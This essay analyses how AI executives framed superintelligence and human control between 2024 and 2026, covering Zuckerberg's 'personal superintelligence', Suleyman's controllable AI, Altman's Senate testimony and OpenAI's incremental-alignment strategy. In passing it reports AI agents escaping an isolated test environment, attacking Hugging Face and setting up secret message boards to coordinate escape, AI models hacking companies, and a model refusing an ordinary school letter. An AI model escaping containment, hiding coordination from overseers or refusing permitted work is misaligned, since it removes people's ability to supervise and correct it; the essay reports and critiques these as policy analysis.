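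Two sentences of Zuckerberg's letter concern safety. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it chose to open source. He did not name any of the concerns before returning to the goal of empowering people as much as possible. Near the end he described two possible futures, one in which superintelligence is a tool for personal empowerment and one in which it is a force "focused on replacing large swaths of society". In both, people decide what superintelligence is used for, and he did not mention the possibility that it might not follow anyone's decisions.

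The remark about open source is the only specific precaution in the letter. For Meta, open source mostly means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. Nolan (2025) noted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to* that Zuckerberg had argued a year earlier that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it prevented power from concentrating in a few companies. He had also said in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source.

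This precaution, the only one in the letter, conflicts with Zuckerberg's main promise. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall, monitor or shut down the copies. A company that withholds the weights keeps some ability to correct its system but distributes it less widely. Zuckerberg did not discuss how Meta would choose between the precaution and the promise.

### The article and the essay of 2026

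Zuckerberg published his next statement as two texts, so reports give two dates for it. The first was an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered the same day. The second was Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. Pixel Envy's *Annotating Mark Zuckerberg's Latest Thought Leadership Essay* describes the August text as a much longer version of the July one. It is 6,542 words long, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, and uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times.

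In July, Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". In August he added the question of what people would direct it towards. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised the July article's message, according to *Mark Zuckerberg warns against AI power concentration*. So did Alexandr Wang, who worked for Zuckerberg by then and issued his own warning in November.

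Most of the argument rests on thought experiments. Zuckerberg asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argued, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more money and skill. He argued similarly that a single company with superintelligence would beat all its competitors.

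His cybersecurity example is the most important, because it concerns a capability that AI systems already have to some degree. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any technical system, since nobody else could find the weaknesses first. If everyone had one, people would find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems, leaving attackers fewer to exploit. Zuckerberg pointed out that widely used open source software has benefited from having many people look for flaws. He expected the case for wide access to become conclusive once superintelligence could make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

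The argument that equal access makes everyone safer is sound if defenders repair their systems faster than attackers can exploit them. Zuckerberg seems to have doubted that defenders would be faster immediately after a model's release. He proposed that leading laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models so that engineers could strengthen critical systems before the public release. The government would not need this head start if equal access made everyone safer from the first day.

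In all three examples, the superintelligence does exactly what its owner wants, and the outcome depends only on how many people own one. The examples illustrate well why concentration of power is dangerous, but they can't show what would happen if the lawyer stopped following its client's instructions.

Zuckerberg also redefined alignment. He wrote that most laboratories use alignment to enforce a centralised set of values, and gave the example of a model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He wanted agents to share the goals and values of the person they work for, within legal and safety limits. He argued that people would not trust an agent with sensitive matters if it acted against their interests, so if billions of people were using and scrutinising such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals'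 interests."

Altman's plan put alignment before wide adoption, whereas Zuckerberg treated wide adoption as proof that alignment was already solved. But adoption, like human feedback, only measures whether users are satisfied. Billions of people use social media feeds, many of them on Meta's platforms, even though Altman gave those feeds as an example of misaligned AI.

Near the end of the essay, Zuckerberg raised the possibility that AI might gain enough power to put "humanity in peril", and he called maintaining control over AI the ultimate question of balance of power. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a critical column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that Zuckerberg saw no danger in losing control of the systems. But the column is right about his remedy. Zuckerberg proposed to counter the threat from AI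 itself in the same way as the threat from governments and monopolies, by having many agents and several laboratories hold each other in check. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

### How Suleyman and Altman treated control

At Microsoft, Suleyman also redefined superintelligence, but he made human control part of its meaning. His announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), defined "humanist superintelligence" as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned" and in the service of humanity. His essay from the same day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), started from the ordinary meaning and asked how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system that its makers intended to keep getting smarter than people.

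He thought a system that continuously improves itself would need containing and aligning "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee its safety. Until somebody found one, he wanted people to consider paths away from superintelligence as well as towards it. Few heads of AI laboratories had conceded as much when announcing their own plans.

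Microsoft's alternative was a set of systems with limited autonomy, most of them specialised in one field. Suleyman's main example was medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's system solved up to 85 percent of the difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes as a challenge for readers. Human doctors solve about 20 percent at most. A system like this is far better than people at only one thing, so it isn't superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman argued that specialised systems would be easier to align and contain. That is plausible, because a diagnostic system has fewer ways to act on the world and doctors can compare its answers with what happens to their patients.

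However, defining a system as controllable does not make it controllable. If Microsoft built a very capable system and then lost control of it, the system would no longer count as humanist superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous. Suleyman also promised AI that would always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", which is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knows how to guarantee safety. His first proposed product, a companion for everyone that would help its user learn, act and get things done, is much closer to Zuckerberg's personal agent than to a diagnostic tool.

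Suleyman accepted that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti thought the concern was genuine but added that it suited Microsoft's business, since companies that buy office software would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable. The sacrifice may therefore have been smaller for Microsoft than for a company selling the most capable model. Suleyman also acknowledged that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster.

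Altman's view of concentrated power changed over the same period. In September 2025 he told Tucker Carlson that he used to worry much more about AI giving power to a handful of people or companies (The Singju Post's *Transcript*). In February 2026 he called the democratisation of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" (Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*), and in April he made who would hold power a central question in OpenAI's principles.

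On 23 August 2026, two weeks after Zuckerberg's essay, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a few companies or people controlled AI and everyone else lost their say. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), he also worried that AI might escape human control, but thought that fear of this could help concentrate power, because people who felt a need to protect the world might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He had made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI and other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-source AI (Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*).

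Altman had a point, since a government trying to keep dangerous AI from most people would probably leave it in the hands of a few. But OpenAI is one of the few companies he was warning about, and it keeps its most powerful models closed. Unlike Zuckerberg, he treated the two dangers as separate, and he still did that autumn. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that he named both in September. In a podcast covered by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* in November, he described people ceding the future to far more capable systems and, as a separate danger, one person, company or country becoming far too powerful.

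Redefining superintelligence can only partly explain why executives said little about control. Suleyman redefined the word but wrote about control at length, and Altman used it in its full sense in January 2025 without explaining how anyone would control such a system. The explanation fits Zuckerberg's 2025 letter best, because readers who accept that superintelligence is a personal assistant have little reason to ask how to restrain it. He may have described it that way to avoid the question, or because Meta makes consumer products and he thought of superintelligence as one.

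### Whether wide distribution keeps people in control

The best case for Zuckerberg's view begins with a gap in the idea of solving alignment. People want different things, and better engineering cannot settle whose aims a single superintelligence should put first. A laboratory that kept the only superintelligence to itself would also leave everyone else defenceless if its owners abused the system or the system went wrong. If many people had agents of similar strength, the others could detect a dangerous one, block it and repair the damage. Wide use would also expose faults to far more people than any laboratory employs, perhaps while the systems were still too weak for mistakes to do much harm.

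That would partly address both loss of control and concentration of power. But it works only if most of the agents remain loyal to their users and do not all fail in the same way. Billions of agents would probably run on a handful of models, and a flaw in one model would affect every copy. Zuckerberg wanted several laboratories with different values for roughly this reason. Different values would not help much, however, if all the laboratories' training methods had the same weakness.

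A cyberattack that Zuckerberg mentioned in his essay shows that one of the two dangers can arise without the other. He cited the attack, on the AI model host Hugging Face, as a case in which people used widely available open models to repair weaknesses. The attacker was one of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep inside an isolated test environment. Platformer reports that agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape, and set up new ones after OpenAI found and deleted the first. Open models may well have helped with the repairs. But nobody had seized OpenAI's models or disputed its ownership of them, and that ownership did not give it control over what its agents did. OpenAI was able to step in, so the episode was not loss of control in the strict sense, and the systems involved were well short of superintelligence.

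Zuckerberg promised users a fully private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see their information. This is a sensible safeguard against concentrated power, including Meta's, but it would make it much harder for Meta to notice an agent misbehaving. Users would have to supervise the agent themselves, and a superintelligent agent would by definition be far more capable than they are.

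Wide access doesn't fully solve concentration of power either. OpenAI accepted in its April principles that access alone was not enough and that more people also needed a part in governing AI (Shubham, 2026, *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands, says Sam Altman*). Meta would still be very powerful if billions of people used agents that it had trained and ran in its own data centres. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

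Zuckerberg's plan is weakest on recursive self-improvement, although he was frank about the problem. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that refuses to devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power.

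The fraction is very small. Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of all computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence as everyone else from each unit of it. It outweighs the rest when

*k* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

With Zuckerberg's figure of 100 for *k*, the threshold is just under 1 percent.

His solution was for Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much computing power that they could stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote a "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By his own figures, a majority would not be enough, because if 90 percent of computing power served people and 10 percent went to self-improving systems, those systems would still have about 92 percent of the effective intelligence. Laboratories could avoid this by passing each gain in efficiency on to the personal agents. But the agents would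 then run on methods that a self-improving system had invented, and people would have to be able to check those methods. They would again face the problem of supervising a system more intelligent than they are, which a balance of power was supposed to make less important.

Zuckerberg also wanted all laboratories to monitor the objectives of self-improving systems and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour, but he did not say what an adjustment would involve. Meta gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. This limited what Zuckerberg could decide alone, but it covers only releases, and by his own account the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

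He took a similar approach to biological weapons, arguing that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely done so, and that society should change its strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Platformer objected that he never explained how this would work for a harm that people cannot recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection applies equally to loss of control and to Altman's hope that society would learn from its mistakes.

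Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made the most direct reply. AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. In a statement quoted by Chan and Ortutay, Aguirre asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter", faster and more capable. The incidents don't prove that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, but they do show that developers were failing to contain much weaker systems, so Zuckerberg needs to explain why control would become easier.

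Aguirre wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and steer companies towards "controllable AI tools". The full title of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and building something else. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argued for tools built for particular purposes, with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. Zuckerberg and Aguirre both say they want AI to be a tool. Zuckerberg thinks a superintelligence can be one if everybody has it, while Aguirre thinks people should build tools instead because they could not control a superintelligence.

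Aguirre's proposal has its own difficulty, because somebody would have to enforce the pause and decide who gets access. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a trade-off over access. Restricting powerful models may reduce some risks, but spreading them more widely may be needed to counter concentration of power, and "neither extreme is likely to lead to good results". A government strong enough to stop every company from building superintelligence would also be well placed to build one itself.

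## What investors, recruits and Washington rewarded

Zuckerberg and Suleyman redefined superintelligence. Altman mostly kept the word's ordinary meaning, so his near silence about control in late 2024 and most of 2025 needs another explanation. It may be that executives who announce superintelligence are speaking to investors, potential recruits and governments as well as the public. If these audiences reward talk of the goal and penalise talk of systems that nobody can control, executives would have reason to talk more about the goal and less about control, even if they had nothing to hide.

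### How the same incentives could do both

An investor buys a share of a company's future profits. A chatbot competes for part of a customer's software budget, while a superintelligence could in principle do most of the work in the economy, so announcing the goal gives investors a reason to expect far larger profits. A promise to stop under certain conditions does the opposite. Suppose that a finished system would be worth *V*, that it costs *C* to build, and that there is a probability *q* that the company decides not to release it. The expected profit is

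(1 − *q*) × *V* − *C*

Talk of superintelligence raises *V*, and a stopping condition raises *q* if investors believe it. With *V* at $300 billion and *C* at $100 billion, a 20 percent chance of stopping cuts the expected profit by 30 percent, from $200 billion to $140 billion. The cut is larger than 20 percent because the company spends *C* whether or not it releases anything.

Other kinds of safety talk have less predictable effects on investors. A warning that AI is dangerous may worry them, or it may suggest how powerful the product will be, which is why some critics call such warnings hype. A convincing method of control ought to please them, since a company that has one is less likely to have to stop. If so, investors have reason to dislike stopping conditions but not explanations of how control would work, unless an explanation is so thin that it draws attention to the lack of a convincing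 method.

Recruits are harder to predict. Many researchers want to work on the most ambitious project available, and those who receive shares have the same financial interest as investors. But some care a great deal about controlling AI. Jan Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Employees can also put direct pressure on a company, as OpenAI's staff did when they rebelled against Altman's dismissal in 2023.

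Officials want jobs and a national lead in technology, and an executive who promises both can hope for building permits and electricity in return. Officials find it hard to leave an industry alone when its own leaders call it dangerous, so an executive who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to keep quiet about uncontrolled systems.

There is some direct evidence of this motive. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely recounted in The Obsolete Newsletter how Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely drew on, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. The story is second-hand and a decade old, and Zuckerberg had never stressed the danger himself, but it matches the proposed mechanism.

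Lovely argued that as AI laboratories grew, investors, lawyers and regulators had pushed their founders to play down the risk of extinction, and thought that fear of regulation might be the strongest of these pressures. If the companies had ever needed fears of doomsday to attract money and engineers, they no longer did. Altman was coming to sound like the heads of the largest technology companies, who, apart from Musk, had always played down extinction. In 2015 he had joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think humanity would go extinct.

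Lovely acknowledged that Altman and others might simply have changed their minds as they watched AI develop. An employee at one of the companies told him that the founders' concern about extinction was usually genuine. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one.

### Meta's spending and its pitch

Meta urgently needed to recruit in 2025. TechRepublic's *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab* reported that Meta's AI division had struggled to keep pace with rivals. On 12 June the company agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, and to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a team working on superintelligence. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion, though other outlets put it closer to $15 billion.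 The deal was Meta's second largest, after WhatsApp. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Wang was a large part of what Meta was paying for.

*Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) appeared in Fortune on the day of Zuckerberg's letter about personal superintelligence. Goldman reported hundreds of millions of dollars in offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic, on top of tens of billions a year for data centres. She judged that the pitch did not measure up to the spending, because Zuckerberg's vision seemed small beside other AI leaders' promises to transform science or society. She asked whether even the best-paid researchers need a mission to inspire them.

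Her criticism also suggests that the letter was meant more for investors than for researchers. Meta had attached the word superintelligence to its new team seven weeks before Zuckerberg explained what he meant by it. During those weeks, researchers could take the word as a sign that Meta intended to compete with the most ambitious laboratories, and the pay offers gave them another reason to join. The letter came out on 30 July, the day Meta reported its quarterly results. Investors would have wanted to know what Meta planned to sell to justify its spending. A personal assistant that runs on Meta's glasses is a reasonable answer, but it is much less obviously attractive to researchers who want to build a machine that outthinks humanity.

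This fits the idea that incentives led executives to talk more about superintelligence as a goal. It does less to explain why Zuckerberg named no safety concerns. A paragraph on how Meta would supervise its systems would hardly have put off a researcher with an offer of that size, and it might have attracted a few who were worried about working there.

### OpenAI's posts and its deals

Meta could fund much of its AI programme from its advertising profits, but OpenAI depended on outside money. Altman's posts are therefore the best place to check whether executives timed their announcements for investors. The table pairs five of his posts with whichever of four prominent funding and infrastructure deals was closest in date.

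| Altman's post | Nearest of the four deals | Post came |
|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, 23 September 2024 | $6.6 billion funding round, 2 October 2024 | 9 days before |
| *Reflections*, 5 January 2025 | Stargate data centres, $500 billion planned, 21 January 2025 | 16 days before |
| *Three Observations*, 9 February 2025 | Stargate, 21 January 2025 | 19 days after |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, 10 June 2025 | $40 billion funding round, 31 March 2025 | 71 days after |
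| *Abundant Intelligence*, 23 September 2025 | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion, 22 September 2025 | 1 day after |

The close timing in the first two rows could be coincidence. Altman forecast superintelligence nine days before OpenAI closed what was then one of the largest private funding rounds in history, and he made it a goal sixteen days before he announced Stargate beside President Trump. But OpenAI made so many deals that some of its posts were likely to land near one. If it made four deals a year, the sixteen-day windows before them would cover 64 days out of 365. If Altman had picked five dates at random, there would be about a one in five chance of two or more falling inside those windows. The match is even less surprising than that, because the window was chosen to fit the dates and OpenAI made other large agreements in the same year.

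Deals of this size also take months to negotiate. Newspapers were reporting on the October funding round weeks before *The Intelligence Age* appeared, so the essay can't have won over most of the investors, though it may have reassured some. The timing of *Reflections* had a different reason, since Altman wrote it as a belated post for the second anniversary of ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2025).

The content of the posts is better evidence of what investors rewarded than their dates. In *Three Observations*, Altman argued that investors had no reason to slow down. But he left superintelligence out of *Abundant Intelligence*, his post about building data centres, where he probably would have used the word if investors rewarded it. They seem to have wanted evidence that demand for computing power would keep growing, which Altman could give them by talking about a cure for cancer.

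### Two Senate hearings

Washington's effect is easier to study because Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 and again two years later. The first hearing, before a Judiciary subcommittee, took place six days before he, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, and independent experts would audit the results.

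One of the tests would look for models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) put it, meaning that they could copy themselves and escape to other computers. Altman was describing a way people might lose control and proposing a stopping condition that someone outside OpenAI would enforce.

Altman was more guarded about the danger itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher testifying beside him, said that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" and that this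 could happen in many ways, but he did not say what they were.

On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he predicted AGI during President Trump's time in office and gave three sentences to safety. He wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that its capabilities would create new risks, which was why OpenAI tested its models "relentlessly" by trying to break them. He spent much longer on the falling cost of AI and the need for more infrastructure. He also repeated the argument from *Three Observations* that more investment would bring more gains.

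The change is clearest in Altman's answer to Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, at the 2025 hearing. Cruz asked what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Two years earlier Altman had himself proposed a form of prior approval, with licences and tests that a model must pass before release. He told Senator Mazie Hirono then that he wanted licences for models as they approached AGI, not for the models of 2023. By 2025 he thought AGI was less than four years away, so by his own earlier reasoning the need for licences had become more urgent.

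He still supported some rules. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and he called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process. But he now opposed requirements that could delay or block a release.

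Altman had good reasons to please the committee. In his opening remarks Cruz said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported safety rules, and any federal law on AI would probably have to go through him. All four executives who testified urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. Altman needed power stations, chips and permits for Stargate. It would have been awkward to ask the government to help him build faster while warning that people might not be able to control the result.

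Yet the executives' answers did not depend only on their audience. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, should set standards for AI, the executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave all said yes. Altman said he didn't think it was needed but that it could be helpful. He was speaking to the same senators and also wanted their support, so his reluctance must have come partly from OpenAI's position or his own opinion.

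Altman's written testimony in 2025 did not mention superintelligence either, although he had named it as OpenAI's next aim four months earlier. He wrote instead about AGI, which he defined modestly as a system able to handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The Senate hearing may help explain why he said less about control, but he evidently did not consider senators an audience for the goal of superintelligence.

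### Vance's speech and the race with China

Vice President JD Vance had told the industry what the new administration wanted to hear in a speech on 11 February 2025, at an international summit in Paris that Altman also attended. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the subject of an earlier summit in the series (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025, transcript). He said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and factories. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025).

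Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. An executive who repeated Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would now risk looking like someone trying to shut out competitors. Vance's suspicion had some basis, since a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. But it meant that he put the least trust in warnings from the people best placed to describe the danger.

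Vance did add that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, still welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Vance did not encourage anyone to announce superintelligence as a goal. He said that industry leaders who talked about workers' fear of being replaced had missed the point, and he promised that AI would never replace human beings. That promise is hard to reconcile with superintelligence. The administration wanted powerful American tools that would make workers more productive, and an executive could satisfy it by talking about chips, jobs and medicine without mentioning superintelligence.

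Rivalry with China gave executives a stronger reason to announce ambitious goals. Pillay (2025), in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, found that many people, even some who thought AI could destroy humanity, believed any American slowdown would let China pull ahead. On this view, building the most powerful AI is a public duty, and a company that promises to stop may hand the lead to an authoritarian government. Altman told Cruz at the Senate hearing that American models were the best in the world, but not ahead by "a huge amount of time".

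The argument gives a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to avoid explaining how people would keep control, since a country that lost control of its own AI would not have won anything. Dario Amodei named both dangers in one sentence when he said that building too fast could cost humanity control, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. In 2023, Altman called American leadership "critical" in the same opening statement in which he suggested licensing. By 2025 he was still making the argument about leadership but no longer proposing licensing.

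The dates also show that Washington neither started nor ended the silence about control, though it may have made that silence more comfortable while it lasted. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, before Trump won the election and almost five months before Vance spoke. OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made safety measures mandatory for developers of the largest models. The company wrote again about controlling superintelligent systems in November 2025, when Trump was in office but before his administration's interventions of summer 2026.

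### Companies that raised money while talking about danger

Investors do not seem to have reliably punished talk of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which stressed it, raised $1 billion in September 2024, less than three months after Sutskever and his cofounders launched the company. In April 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a reported valuation of $32 billion, still without a product.

The company is only a partial test, because its founders had promised safety without discussing the danger. Its investors may also have been backing Sutskever himself, one of the most accomplished researchers in the field, and might have done so whatever he called the company. Daniel Gross, the cofounder who had become its chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025 despite its mission.

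Anthropic is a better test, because Amodei described the danger in detail and needed money on the same scale as OpenAI. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework in which it committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Six days later, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion, a stake that regulators went on to examine, as Engadget's *Meta invests $14.8 billion in Scale AI and recruits its CEO* (2025) mentions. Amazon must have been negotiating for some time and presumably knew about the framework, but it still invested, and it put in another $4 billion in November 2024.

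Later investments were larger. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. In February 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company announced a further $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors had been discussing that round before the essay came out, so the essay did not attract them, but they still invested after it was published.

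These cases don't necessarily refute the incentive explanation. Anthropic's early backers were unusual. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on the risks of AI, led its first large round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent supporter of similar causes, led the second. By the time ordinary investors arrived, Anthropic had a reputation for caution that helped it sell reliable models to businesses. Another company could not easily have copied that reputation, and OpenAI would have gained less by sounding like its rival. Anthropic might also have raised more if Amodei had kept quiet.

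Lovely pointed out that Amodei also changed his emphasis. Amodei published the optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace* six weeks before Amazon's second investment in Anthropic. Like the timing of Altman's posts and OpenAI's deals, this proves little, but Anthropic did feel many of the same pressures.

These defences make it plausible that talking about danger hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, but they do not show that the harm was great enough to explain what Altman left out. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, whose chief executive wrote at length about losing control of AI, so other chief executives could probably have written a few paragraphs on the subject without losing their funding. Pillay quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on the gap between idealistic public statements and the "hard-nosed business logic" behind companies' decisions. Her example is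 teams that had to skip steps to beat a competitor to a launch. Such commercial pressure affects what a company does about safety even when its executives talk freely about safety.

Incentives are most useful for explaining why executives set almost no firm conditions for stopping. Investors, senators and the argument about China all gave them a reason not to promise to stop, and even Amodei, who had the most to gain from sounding cautious, made no such promise in his essays. Incentives also explain fairly well why Altman backed away from licensing and why Meta suddenly adopted the word "superintelligence" when it needed to recruit. They explain much less well why executives didn't describe how people would keep control. These audiences had little reason to object to a good method, and a company that had one could have used it to impress investors, reassure senators and attract researchers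 like Leike. More likely, the executives had no method to describe, or they expected to find one while building the systems.

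## Treating control as a problem to be solved along the way

An executive who says little about controlling superintelligence may sincerely expect the company to learn how to control it through ordinary development. On this view, a company builds a model, finds and fixes its faults, and uses it to help build the next one. By the time the company is close to building superintelligence, it will know how to supervise it. OpenAI has stated this belief publicly, so outsiders can judge how sound it is and whether it explains what Altman left out of his posts.

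### How the argument runs

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest account of this approach. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a company could only practise for that moment, and should treat its current systems with more caution than their apparent power warranted, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

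The rest of the argument follows from this change of view:

1. AI becomes more capable by degrees, so each model is a fair guide to the next.
2. Releasing a model reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, while the model is still too weak for them to do lasting harm.
3. Developers repair the faults and build what they have learned into the next model.
4. Each generation of models does more of the safety research, so the help available grows with the difficulty of the problem.
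5. Nobody needs a separate plan for superintelligence now, because people and models much closer to it will be better placed to make one.

OpenAI came close to stating this conclusion when it wrote, "Instead of working backward from hypothetical end states, we move forward taking incremental steps". A controlled superintelligence is one such end state. OpenAI also warned against assuming that current training methods produce alignment by default, and called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. It believed that people could harness greater intelligence to align superintelligence, but added that "it's not yet proven".

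OpenAI's Superalignment team had earlier planned to build an automated alignment researcher, based on the idea that AI would help align AI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer restated the idea on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI wanted to build automated researchers that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so that each generation of AI would help make the next one safer and easier to control. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this the AI laboratories' main alignment strategy.

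Greg Brockman defended the approach that same month in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer asked how OpenAI avoids leaving problems for a future AI to solve. Brockman answered that AI always takes a little longer to reach that point than people expect, so developers should build controls now and be ready to remove some of them later, like training wheels. The interviewer also asked whether AI systems that need fewer and fewer rules would end up uncontrollable. Brockman replied that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", and that OpenAI was building controllable systems step by step.

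He had said earlier in the interview that people must keep control of AI forever, but he did not describe how they would control a system that outthinks them. The closest he came was discussing monitorability, the ability to follow what a model is doing. He thought OpenAI could see how to make progress on that.

Acting first and understanding later can be reasonable when the results can be verified, as one of Brockman's stories shows. OpenAI used one of its models to improve a chip the company was designing. With a month left before a deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the model's changes and letting it look for more. They let it continue, and when they read the changes afterwards, they found several that had been on their own list. They could wait because they had written the design in a way that let them verify that the changes were correct before understanding them,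 but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is aligned.

### Whether faults appear early enough

The argument works only if capability grows slowly enough for developers to find and repair faults, serious faults appear before they can do irreparable harm, and AI speeds up safety research about as much as capability research.

Brockman's interview contains evidence for and against gradual progress. OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. Instead the boundary was blurry, as a believer in gradual progress would have predicted, and Brockman thought most people would place it somewhere around Astra or the models immediately before and after it. But he also said growth that looks like a smooth exponential from a distance consists of paradigm shifts when seen close up. Safety teams have to deal with those shifts because they work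 on one model at a time.

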